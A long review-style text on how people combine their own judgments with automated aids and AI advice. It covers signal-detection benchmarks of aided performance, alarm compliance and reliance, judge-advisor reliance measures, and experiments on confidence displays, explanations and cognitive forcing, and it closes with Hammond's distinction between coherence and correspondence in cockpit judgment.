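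| Strategy | How the person combines the two judgments | Predicted minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the two sets of evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive judge | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages them with equal weight | +0.92 |
| Ideal threshold shift | Moves the threshold by the right amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| Either says yes | Says "orange" unless both judges say "blue" | +0.46 |
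| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive judge | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in a random 93% of cases | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

Participants did better than coin-flippers but clearly worse than the five most efficient strategies. The aid raised their d′ by 0.54. Moving their thresholds by the right amount would have raised it by 1.23, so they got less than half of the benefit available from yes-or-no advice.

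Participants' overall sensitivity came closest to what probability matching would produce, but they probably weren't using that strategy, because it would have made them agree with the aid far more often. Bartlett and McCarley favor the explanation that participants moved their thresholds too little. Their thresholds after the aid's two answers were 1.14 standard deviations apart, compared with an ideal of 2.38.

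An analyst who only correlated people's answers with the aid's could miss this. Someone who is right 84% of the time alone will agree with this aid in about 79% of cases without looking at it. If they settle the disagreements by flipping a coin, agreement rises to about 90%. That looks like excellent calibration to an aid that is right 93% of the time, yet their accuracy would be only about 88%. Researchers can detect the shortfall only by comparing that accuracy with the calculated ceiling.

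### Why graded advice did not help

Participants did no better when the aid reported the strength of its evidence. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the two experiments with strength ratings, and by 0.55 in the one without them.

Given how the researchers generated the ratings, the aid had about a 71% chance of being right when its rating was 0.3 and more than a 99% chance when its rating was 2. Participants could have followed the aid when its rating was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low. But the researchers told them only that higher ratings were more reliable, so participants would have had to learn from experience what a particular number meant.

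The format of the aid's ratings doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a follow-up, *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) gave the strength of the evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and in another experiment as words with or without a visual scale. A likelihood ratio states directly how strongly the evidence favours one answer. Performance was similar with every format and again matched some of the least efficient strategies. After the first study, Bartlett and McCarley had suggested that people might ignore the ratings to save effort, which would explain why changing the format made little difference.

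Graded advice may even make people less accurate. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked students to search simulated subway baggage for weapons with an aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. With the 90% aid, students who saw only "Danger" or "Safe" did better than the aid alone. When the same aid could also say "Warning" or "Possible safe", students' d′ fell to 1.87, well below the aid's 2.56. Only six students used the aid at each level of reliability, so these figures are very uncertain. Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the aid, though Bartlett and McCarley found that people typically are.

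### Good aids and hard tasks

Bartlett and McCarley's results also hold in larger studies of realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports three experiments in which people searched X-ray images for knives with a 93% reliable aid. They came closest to the coin-flip strategy, so they used the aid even less efficiently than the people sorting dots did. Changing when the aid gave its answer or how common the knives were made little difference.

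*Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants who had help from a facial recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone, and their results were again closest to the least efficient strategies.

People seem to combine judgments better with each other than with an aid. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators.

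The shortfall also grows as the aid becomes more useful. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty with 127 participants. People fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they didn't increase their reliance on the aid enough in either situation.

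The more accurate an aid is, the more operators should adjust to its advice. If an aid is equally accurate on targets and non-targets and is right 80% of the time, the operator should require 16 times as much evidence to call a case a target after silence as after an alarm. The ratio rises to 81 for a 90% aid and 361 for a 95% aid. Suppose an operator who is right 69% of the time alone uses the ratio of 16 with every aid, and half the cases are targets. With the 80% aid, they will be right 81% of the time, slightly better than the aid alone. With the 95% aid, they will be right only 93% of the time, two points worse than if they had copied it, because they give its advice too little weight.

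Shifting thresholds too little may be only part of the problem. People could instead judge some cases for themselves and copy the aid in others at random, whatever their own evidence. This explanation fitted Bartlett and McCarley's data about as well as small threshold shifts did. They favoured threshold shifts because random copying would have required participants to differ implausibly widely, from never deferring to the aid to always deferring.

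The explanations predict different mistakes. An operator who shifts their threshold too little overrules the aid mostly when their own evidence is strong, whereas one who copies the aid at random is just as likely to overrule it when that evidence is weak. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, had participants classify numerical readings at two levels of difficulty, then compared the explanations. A mixture fitted best, in which people sometimes shifted their threshold too little and sometimes deferred to the aid. If so, persuading operators to respond more strongly to alarms would correct only part of the inefficiency.

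### Displays that explain the advice

Unlike a confidence rating, an explanation lets operators check how the aid reached its answer and look for errors. Researchers at the University of Western Australia and their colleagues have tested this in a task where participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. An aid recommends one based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Hazards such as thunderstorms change these figures, and the aid sometimes overlooks a hazard or miscalculates its effect.

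Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 participants an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. All of them saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Some also saw which hazards it had included and how much each had changed the scores, so that they could compare its calculation with the map. These participants made faster and more accurate decisions and reported less workload than those who saw only the scores.

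The fuller display eliminated the extra tendency to reject correct advice from the less reliable aid but did not reduce the extra tendency to accept wrong advice from the more reliable one. Participants may have stopped checking an aid that was nearly always right, in which case they could not have benefited from an explanation of its errors.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) compared explanations with confidence ratings in the same kind of task. Its 131 participants used a 75% reliable aid for 200 missions, half with a brief explanation and half with a detailed one. About half the participants were also given the aid's confidence rating, which was either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

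Detailed explanations made participants more accurate and faster, while confidence ratings had no overall effect. When the rating was lower, participants rejected more of the aid's wrong advice but also more of its right advice. In signal detection terms, they moved their threshold for accepting advice without becoming much better at telling good advice from bad.

Explanations can also make people more inclined to agree with an aid. In two earlier studies by the same group, detailed explanations helped participants accept correct advice more than they helped them reject wrong advice. Who sets the level of detail does not seem to matter. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that participants who could choose the level were no more accurate than those given a fixed one.

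### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Operators can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, which Joachim Meyer called compliance, and by attending to other work while it is silent, which he called reliance. His meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, while misses should mainly reduce reliance because operators have to keep checking for dangers the alarm hasn't caught.

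A designer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Lowering the threshold of the aid in the 5% example until it caught 97% of targets would raise its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 25%. In 1,000 cases, the aid would miss one or two targets instead of five but raise about 235 false alarms instead of 95. An alarm would then multiply the odds of a target by about 4 instead of 9, and silence would divide them by about 25. Operators should therefore respond less strongly to this aid's alarms and rely more on its silence. When false alarms make people respond slowly to alarms or ignore them, researchers call this the "cry-wolf" effect, but up to a point it is calibrated behaviour.

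*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested both effects with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a simple stand-in for flying. They also watched a traffic display in the corner of the screen, where a new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds. They clicked on any aircraft they expected to pass within three miles. An alert helped them, but it was wrong for 20 of the 80 aircraft in each run. These errors were 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first experiment, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second, which used twelve new pilots.

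| | 10 misses, 10 false alarms | 4 misses, 16 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alert's own d′ (yes-or-no version) | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| Pilots' d′ with the alert | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error on the flying task | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots flew about 11% more accurately when the alert missed fewer conflicts. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to the pilots relying more on the alert's silence, which freed them to attend to flying. The additional false alarms did not interrupt them enough to cancel the benefit.

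The evidence that false alarms weakened the pilots' response was only partial. Pilots whose alert gave more false alarms took about a second longer to respond when the flying task was easy, but not when it was hard. Another measure used reaction times to conflicts that the yes-or-no alert had caught or missed. By that measure, the same pilots responded more readily to its alarms and also relied more on its silence. Dependence on alarms and dependence on silence can therefore rise together, even when a designer accepts more false alarms to reduce misses.

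The large rise in the pilots' sensitivity is harder to explain. The second alert was slightly more sensitive, but this could explain only a small part of the gain. If the first group had combined their own evidence with the alert's perfectly, their own d′ would have been about 1.34. Pilots with that d′ could have reached 2.04 at most with the better alert, far below 3.38. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave pilots more time to see how each encounter developed, but acknowledge that much of the improvement remains unexplained. The groups were also small, and the second may have been better at the task.

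Wickens and Colcombe also tested an alert with a middle level for uncertain cases. Like Bartlett and McCarley, they found no general benefit from graded advice. In their first experiment, the pilots flew slightly worse with the graded alert.

They recommend alerting systems that miss few dangers, but warn against extending their result to alarms that are usually false. About half the aircraft in their experiments were on course for a conflict, so about 70% of the alarms were right. When danger is rare, most alarms may be false, and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger.

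### Rare targets, shared evidence and effort

Most of these experiments make targets far more common than they are in real use. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that people miss a high proportion of rare targets, a serious problem for radiologists reading mammograms. An aid could help by prompting radiologists to look again, but they would see so few targets that they could hardly learn from experience how many the aid misses. Participants in the laboratory use the aid badly even though they often learn the right answer within seconds.

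The benchmark can also be too demanding, because the formula assumes that the person and the aid make independent errors. Bartlett and McCarley met this condition by generating their aid's errors independently of the images. But a screener and an aid that examine the same X-ray may both miss a knife that lies edge-on, so the best performance they can reach together is lower than the formula gives. Shared errors still don't explain why people do worse than the aid alone, since they could match it by copying its answers.

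Operators also have goals besides accurate detection. Meyer and Kuchar point out that an aid may be worth having if it saves effort, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A pilot who spots traffic as well as the alarm does may still fly better with the alarm, because the pilot doesn't have to watch the traffic display all the time.

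## Advice experiments: accepting and rejecting AI recommendations case by case

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 46 people each diagnosed 120 cases from lists of symptoms. After a person chose a diagnosis, such as a cold, a screening tool gave its own, such as influenza, and the person could keep or change the first answer. Because the researchers recorded both answers, they could tell in each case whether the person changed their answer after the advice and whether the change was for the better. In most alarm experiments, researchers have only the final answer and must infer the aid's influence from averages.

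### Deciding, seeing the advice and deciding again

Researchers call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of it. A case is informative when the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. Von Felten and colleagues sort these cases into four outcomes, using a scheme that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023.

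| First answer | AI's advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the advice | Over-reliance |

The scheme gives two scores. Relative AI reliance is how often a person changes a wrong answer when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps a right answer when the advice is wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both. Someone who always switches scores 1 and 0, someone who never switches scores 0 and 1, and someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement averages 0.5 on each. A person is therefore telling right advice from wrong only if the two scores add up to more than 1. If one score rises and the other falls by the same amount,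 the person is just switching more or less often.

When the person and the AI initially agree, researchers cannot measure reliance, because the final answer is the same whether the person trusted the AI or ignored it. When a task has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong. If a patient has dengue fever, someone who follows the AI's advice and changes the diagnosis from a cold to influenza becomes neither more nor less accurate, so the two scores exclude these cases.

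### The same behaviour under different measures

Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each case has two possible answers, and the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's. In 100 cases they will agree on 56, of which 48 are right and 8 wrong. Of the 44 disagreements, the AI is right in 32 and the person in 12. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 32 and in 6 of the 12, they end with 74 right answers (48 + 20 + 6).

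| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Right advice rejected | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 20 of 32 (0.63) |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 12 (0.50) |
| Disagreements in which the person followed the AI | 26 of 44 (59%) |
| Right answers | 74, against 80 for accepting everything |

Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used the measures in the top two rows, which they call the traditional view. By those measures this person over-relies badly, accepting 70% of the wrong advice and rejecting only 15% of the right advice. But in 8 of the 14 cases where the person accepted wrong advice, they had already made the same mistake alone. Another ten studies used Schemmer and colleagues' scores, which exclude those cases. By these scores the person seems slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The last two studies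 used a "dominance" view, which separates helpful from harmful influence. In this view, changing from a wrong answer to right advice is called "beneficial over-reliance", although the other two schemes count the same change as a success.

By a decision-theoretic benchmark, this person followed the AI too rarely, which is the opposite of the traditional verdict. The best possible user would follow it in 32 of the 44 disagreements if every AI error were detectable, and in all 44 if none were. This person followed it in 26.

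Guo and colleagues propose a scale for the size of the loss. It runs from the score of the better judge working alone, here 80, to the score of the best possible user, which is 92 if every error is detectable. The gap of 12 is the most that collaboration could add. The person in the example scored 74, which is 6 points below the bottom of the scale, a loss half as large as the possible gain. Measuring the loss in points also avoids a problem with comparing reliance rates, which is that a large departure from the ideal rate may not lower the score. If the person and the AI were equally uninformative, for example, following the AI in 10% or 90% of disagreements would give the same score.

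### An AI with lopsided errors

Von Felten and colleagues gave participants advice from two versions of the screening tool. They trained one on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue cases, and the other on about 96,000 dengue cases and only 11,000 cases of the other two diseases, so the second version diagnosed dengue far too often. On the same test cases, the balanced version was right 82% of the time and the unbalanced one 73%. The researchers then picked 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each, so participants saw two tools that were equally accurate but differed in how their errors were spread.

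With the balanced tool, relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58. Accepting advice at random would give an expected sum of 1, so the observed sum of 1.13 indicates a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong. With the lopsided tool, relative self-reliance rose to 0.75 but relative AI reliance fell to 0.12. On average, participants rejected 88% of the advice that would have corrected them, yet still gave up a right answer in a quarter of the cases where the advice was wrong. The sum was 0.87, which is worse than chance.

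The experiment also tested base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The instructions described the cold as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. In their first answers, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as they should, but chose influenza about as often as a cold. Advice from the balanced tool then lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the lopsided tool raised them by nearly 60%.

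As the trials with the lopsided tool went on, participants also chose dengue more often in their first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice for the case. With the balanced tool, first answers shifted away from dengue and influenza. Participants seem to have picked up a bias from the lopsided tool even though they rejected most of its recommendations. Bass and Pritchett would call this adaptation, and a researcher who looked only at switching would miss it.

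However, the low score with the lopsided tool may partly reflect proper use of the base rates. The researchers generated their cases from a data set in which the three diseases were equally common, but the instructions implied that dengue was very rare. A participant who believed the instructions would therefore misdiagnose many dengue patients at first and then reject correct advice for the same reason, which the score would count as a failure to rely on the tool.

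### A higher score without better discrimination

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All participants saw photographs, specifications and the AI's verdict. Some also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the AI was right about 75% of the cars.

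Appropriate reliance, defined in the study as the share of all final decisions that were right, rose from 61.8% with the plain verdict to 66.9% with both additions. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, so all four groups did worse than the AI alone.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
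| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

From the top row to the bottom row, participants accepted more right advice and caught fewer errors. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the additions made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. When an AI is right 75% of the time, people must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong verdict as a right one to be more accurate than if they accepted every verdict. These participants were 1.4 times as likely with the plain verdict and 1.6 times as likely with both additions.

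The gain in accuracy depended on the AI being fairly good. If people accepted and rejected advice at the same rates but the AI were right only half the time, the additions would raise accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 5.1. If it were right a quarter of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two partial verdicts agreed or not, but participants still treated agreement as evidence of accuracy. Seeing the verdicts agree raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, while seeing them disagree changed almost nothing. Both verdicts came from the same language model, which could easily make the same mistake in both.

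This experiment recorded only one decision per car, after participants had seen the advice. It can therefore show that acceptance rose, but not how often participants who accepted the advice had already reached the same verdict themselves.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the aid's estimate of how likely it is to be right in the current case. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a decision aid for in-flight icing. Pilots who saw its continually updated confidence had fewer icing-related stalls than pilots who knew only its overall reliability.

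In principle, such a display can help even a user who knows nothing about the task to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones, if the figure tracks accuracy and the user responds to it strongly enough.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications. Most participants saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on past cases. The odds of agreeing with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high, and participants found those cases easier.

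But trusting the high-confidence predictions more could not have helped participants in this experiment. Across the eight loans the researchers chose for the main task, the AI was right on two of its four high-confidence predictions and three of its four low-confidence ones. Participants who trusted the confident predictions more were behaving sensibly, given what they knew. The result shows that a confidence display can substantially change how often people accept recommendations, but it provides little evidence on whether a display that accurately reflected the AI's reliability would help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

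Cau and Spano describe a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI more when it was more confident, but there was no evidence that they became more accurate. Tatasciore and colleagues' confidence ratings had much the same effect. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a question-answering study, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

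People may also mistake the AI's certainty for their own. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Among those who received no explanations, the average was 5.88 when the AI was certain and 5.68 when it was not. The difference is small, but people who are more confident in an answer have less reason to check it.

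How an AI's scores are displayed can affect people's choices when two options are close. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people match customers' e-mails to standard replies that an AI had ranked. Half saw a decimal score beside each reply and half saw a traffic light. For one e-mail, the AI ranked the wrong reply first with a score of 0.57 and the right one second with 0.43, and both received a yellow light. In the traffic-light group, 45 of 51 people found the right reply, compared with 35 of 53 in the decimal-score group. The matching lights may have prompted people to read both replies, whereas the decimal scores still showed the wrong reply ahead.

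For another e-mail, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and got a yellow light, while the right one scored 0.24 and got a red light. This time people did better with the numbers than with the lights (51 of 53 were right, compared with 43 of 51). The paper is inconsistent about which e-mail this was. It also has no group without a confidence display, so we can't tell whether either format was better than no display.

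### Stated accuracy

Designers can also tell people how often the aid has been right. This figure is the same for every case, so by itself it cannot help them tell right advice from wrong. It can only help them decide how much to rely on the aid overall.

In most of the experiments that Cau and Spano review, people responded to how accurate a model was or was said to be. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model more often when they read that it had high accuracy, though seeing how it performed could change the effect. Rechkemmer and Yin found in 2022 that stated accuracy also made people switch to the model's answer more often. Kahr and colleagues found that people estimating prison sentences relied more on an accurate model than on an inaccurate one. But He and colleagues found no significant effect of stated accuracy in a loan task in 2023.

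None of these results shows that people responded by the right amount. The students in Sieck and Arkes's study often neglected an equation even though they knew how accurate it was.

### Explanations

The used-car experiment found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, although researchers had hoped that seeing an AI's reasoning would help people notice its errors. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The effect on acceptance was not clearly larger for right advice than for wrong.

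*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports another used-car experiment, this time with a much less accurate AI. In it, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered the input data so that the AI was right only half the time, no better than chance.

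On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once in the twelve decisions and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice reduced their accuracy. Indiscriminate switching would produce these numbers among people who were right 62% of the time without advice, because more of their initial answers would be right than wrong.

Matschak and colleagues' main argument is that explanations can encourage scrutiny and undermine it at the same time. Participants who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and those two attitudes went with more harmful changes. With both attitudes held constant, greater perceived transparency went with fewer harmful changes.

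The link between seeing explanations and behaviour is much weaker. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.11 with harmful changes and 0.04 with helpful ones, both below the threshold of about 0.14 for statistical significance with 200 people. Participants also rated the AI after finishing all twelve cars, so those who had often followed it may have rated it as competent to justify their choices.

An experiment can isolate the effect of an explanation by holding it back until people have responded to the advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had participants answer alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and once more after seeing an explanation. Average confidence barely changed after the prediction, from 3.66 to 3.61, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Accuracy was 48.8% after the explanation, no better than after the prediction alone. *Beyond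 the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Steyvers and colleagues. Their 301 participants were more confident in a language model's answers when its explanations were longer, but no better at telling which answers were right.

Cau and Spano compared four kinds of explanation: similar past applicants, the contribution of each feature, if-then rules, and counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the AI's decision. They expected feature contributions to help most, but the evidence did not meet their threshold for significance. Counterfactuals looked slightly more promising, although participants found them harder to understand. In direct comparisons, no form of assistance was reliably better than another.

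Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that fits this pattern. It found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further.

Guo and colleagues' framework suggests why gains from explanations are so hard to find. An explanation is built from the case and the AI's answer, both of which the user already has, so it gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. Real users may still benefit, because an explanation can save them effort or point to something they overlooked. But it has to help them check the answer, and an explanation that only gives reasons in the answer's favor may just make it more persuasive.

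The more successful explanations make the advice easier to check. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study, for example, could compare the explanations with a map. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A buyer who is told that a car's mileage justifies its price has no comparable way to check this.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

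If people accept advice because evaluating it takes effort, a designer can try to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing so, called cognitive forcing functions. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some participants had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion at once with an explanation, sometimes with a confidence figure as well. The analysis covered 199 people.

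When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time. The thinking prompts reduced this to 48%, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI found it 49% of the time for the same meals, so the prompts removed only part of the harm.

Over all meals, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with the prompts (57%) and without them (56%), so their gains on meals where the AI was wrong must have been roughly offset by losses on meals where it was right. The rounded averages imply that acceptance of right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67% with the prompts. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong suggestions widened from about 8 points to 19, so the prompts seem to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as making them accept fewer overall.

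The improvement didn't raise accuracy, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If people's success rates stayed the same, the prompts would raise accuracy with an AI that is right less than about 80% of the time and lower it with a better one. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

Buçinca and colleagues found that participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater on average for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy between people high and low in this trait, but their loan task did not force anyone to think before seeing the advice.

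One of the three prompts is the decide-advise-decide procedure itself, so asking for a first answer to measure reliance may also change how much people rely on the advice, especially when they are confident in that answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting advice. That is sensible if confident people are usually right, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on the AI too little. Results from this design may not apply to workplaces where the advice is on the screen before the operator has made a judgment.

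### Objections to the experiments

Most participants in these studies are members of the public who do a short online task for a few pounds. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed £2.50, so a participant who guessed earned as much as one who studied every car. Von Felten and colleagues promised a bonus of up to £0.50 for accuracy and then paid it to everyone. Cau and Spano did pay for accuracy, at £0.12 for each loan judged correctly. In about half the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers acknowledged that their participants or tasks were a poor match for real decisions.

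Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. People with little to lose may accept advice to save effort, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them. But people with little to lose may also overrule an AI on a whim, which a professional who has to justify the decision would not do.

A more serious problem is that the advice often differs from what participants have reason to expect. Cau and Spano told people that the AI was 83% accurate, which was true of its past performance, but then showed them a selection of cases in which it was right 62.5% of the time. A participant who relied on it as much as 83% accuracy warrants would therefore look over-reliant. Von Felten and colleagues disguised their study as a company's test of two tools and did not reveal that they had chosen the advice to be right half the time. In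 7 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers had no working AI and wrote the advice themselves to look like an AI's.

Participants also had little chance to learn, because neither Mishra and colleagues nor Matschak and colleagues told them whether their decisions were right. The results therefore describe first encounters with an aid. An operator who uses the same aid for years may do better, although people learn slowly from outcomes even when they see them.

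Tasks with one right answer are also only part of what people now ask of AI. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or can concern a personal or ethical choice with no agreed answer. Accepting a long reply that contains one false sentence does not fit any of the four outcomes.

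These objections weaken any claim about how much professionals over-rely or under-rely on AI advice. They matter less for the repeated finding that interface features change how often people accept advice more than how well they tell good advice from bad, because the groups in each experiment had the same pay, stakes and advice. The overall shortfall is also widespread. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with an AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

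### When the aid is much better than its user

Experimenters usually choose mediocre aids on purpose. Markus and colleagues explain that participants need to see enough good advice to take the system seriously, but only its errors are informative, so participants spend most of their time on cases that reveal little. An AI that was right 99% of the time would make this problem worse. The results therefore apply best to aids that are right between half and three-quarters of the time, and many real aids are better than that.

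The table shows what is left for the user of such an aid to do. It assumes that the user alone is right 60% of the time, that there are two possible answers, and that the user's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

| Aid's accuracy | Disagreements in 100 cases | Disagreements in which the aid is right | Most that perfect checking could add to accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 24 | 24 points |
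| 80% | 44 | 32 | 12 points |
| 95% | 41 | 38 | 3 points |
| 99% | 40.2 | 39.6 | 0.6 points |

A user of the 95% aid will disagree with it in about two cases out of five and will nearly always be wrong when they do. If they keep their own answer in one in ten of the disagreements where the aid is right, they add 3.8 errors per 100 cases, more than they would fix by keeping their own answer every time the aid is wrong. Calibrated reliance here means accepting the aid's answer even when it seems wrong, unless the user has information the aid lacks, such as a radio call that the alarm does not detect. A different reading of the same evidence is not a good enough reason to override it.

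This policy makes it hard to notice if the aid gets worse. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The user's disagreements with it rise only from 41 to 43 in 100 cases, a change that nobody would notice. The user's own opinion is too unreliable to serve as a test of the aid. To detect the decline, someone has to compare the aid's past answers with what turned out to be true, which would show 15 errors in 100 cases instead of 5.

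## Accuracy and consistency as two standards for judgment in the cockpit

A pilot descending through cloud can't see the ground or wait to find out whether the autopilot was right, but can check whether the autopilot's settings, the instrument readings and the planned descent are consistent. Unlike a decision aid, an autopilot carries out its settings instead of recommending them. The pilot must still decide whether to accept what it is doing, and a mismatch among the instruments may be the only sign that something is wrong.

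### Correspondence and coherence

Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for evaluating a judgment. Correspondence is accuracy, meaning that the judgment matches the facts, and coherence is consistency, meaning that it fits logically with all the relevant information.

A pilot who looks out of the window and judges that the runway is three miles away meets the standard of correspondence if it is three miles away. A pilot who believes the autopilot is flying a gentle descent, while the instruments show the aircraft losing 3,000 feet a minute, fails the standard of coherence. The belief and the reading can't both be right, even if the pilot doesn't yet know which is wrong.

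*Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes Hammond's 1996 definitions of correspondence and coherence. Researchers who study correspondence ask whether a judgment is accurate, even if the person cannot justify it, while those who study coherence ask whether the reasoning is consistent, even if the conclusion is false or nobody can check it. Hammond argued that this difference explains why researchers disagree about human competence. People often look irrational when researchers compare their answers with the rules of probability, but capable when researchers compare their predictions with events.

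### Intuition and analysis

Hammond also distinguished intuition from analysis, and readers easily confuse this with the distinction between coherence and correspondence. Analysis proceeds by conscious steps that a person can defend, while intuition produces an answer without such steps. A pilot can use either intuition or analysis to pursue coherence or correspondence.

| | Intuition | Analysis |
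|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | An experienced pilot looks at the runway and sees that it is time to descend | A novice calculates where to start the descent from height and distance |
| Coherence | A pilot glances at the instruments and senses that the nose is too low for this approach | A pilot compares the autopilot's mode, its target and the descent rate |

The outline of Hammond's 1996 book, printed in the Brunswik Society's newsletter, treats the two distinctions as separate disputes. Hammond proposed to settle the "rivalry" between intuition and analysis by compromise, and the "tension" between coherence and correspondence by showing that they complement each other.

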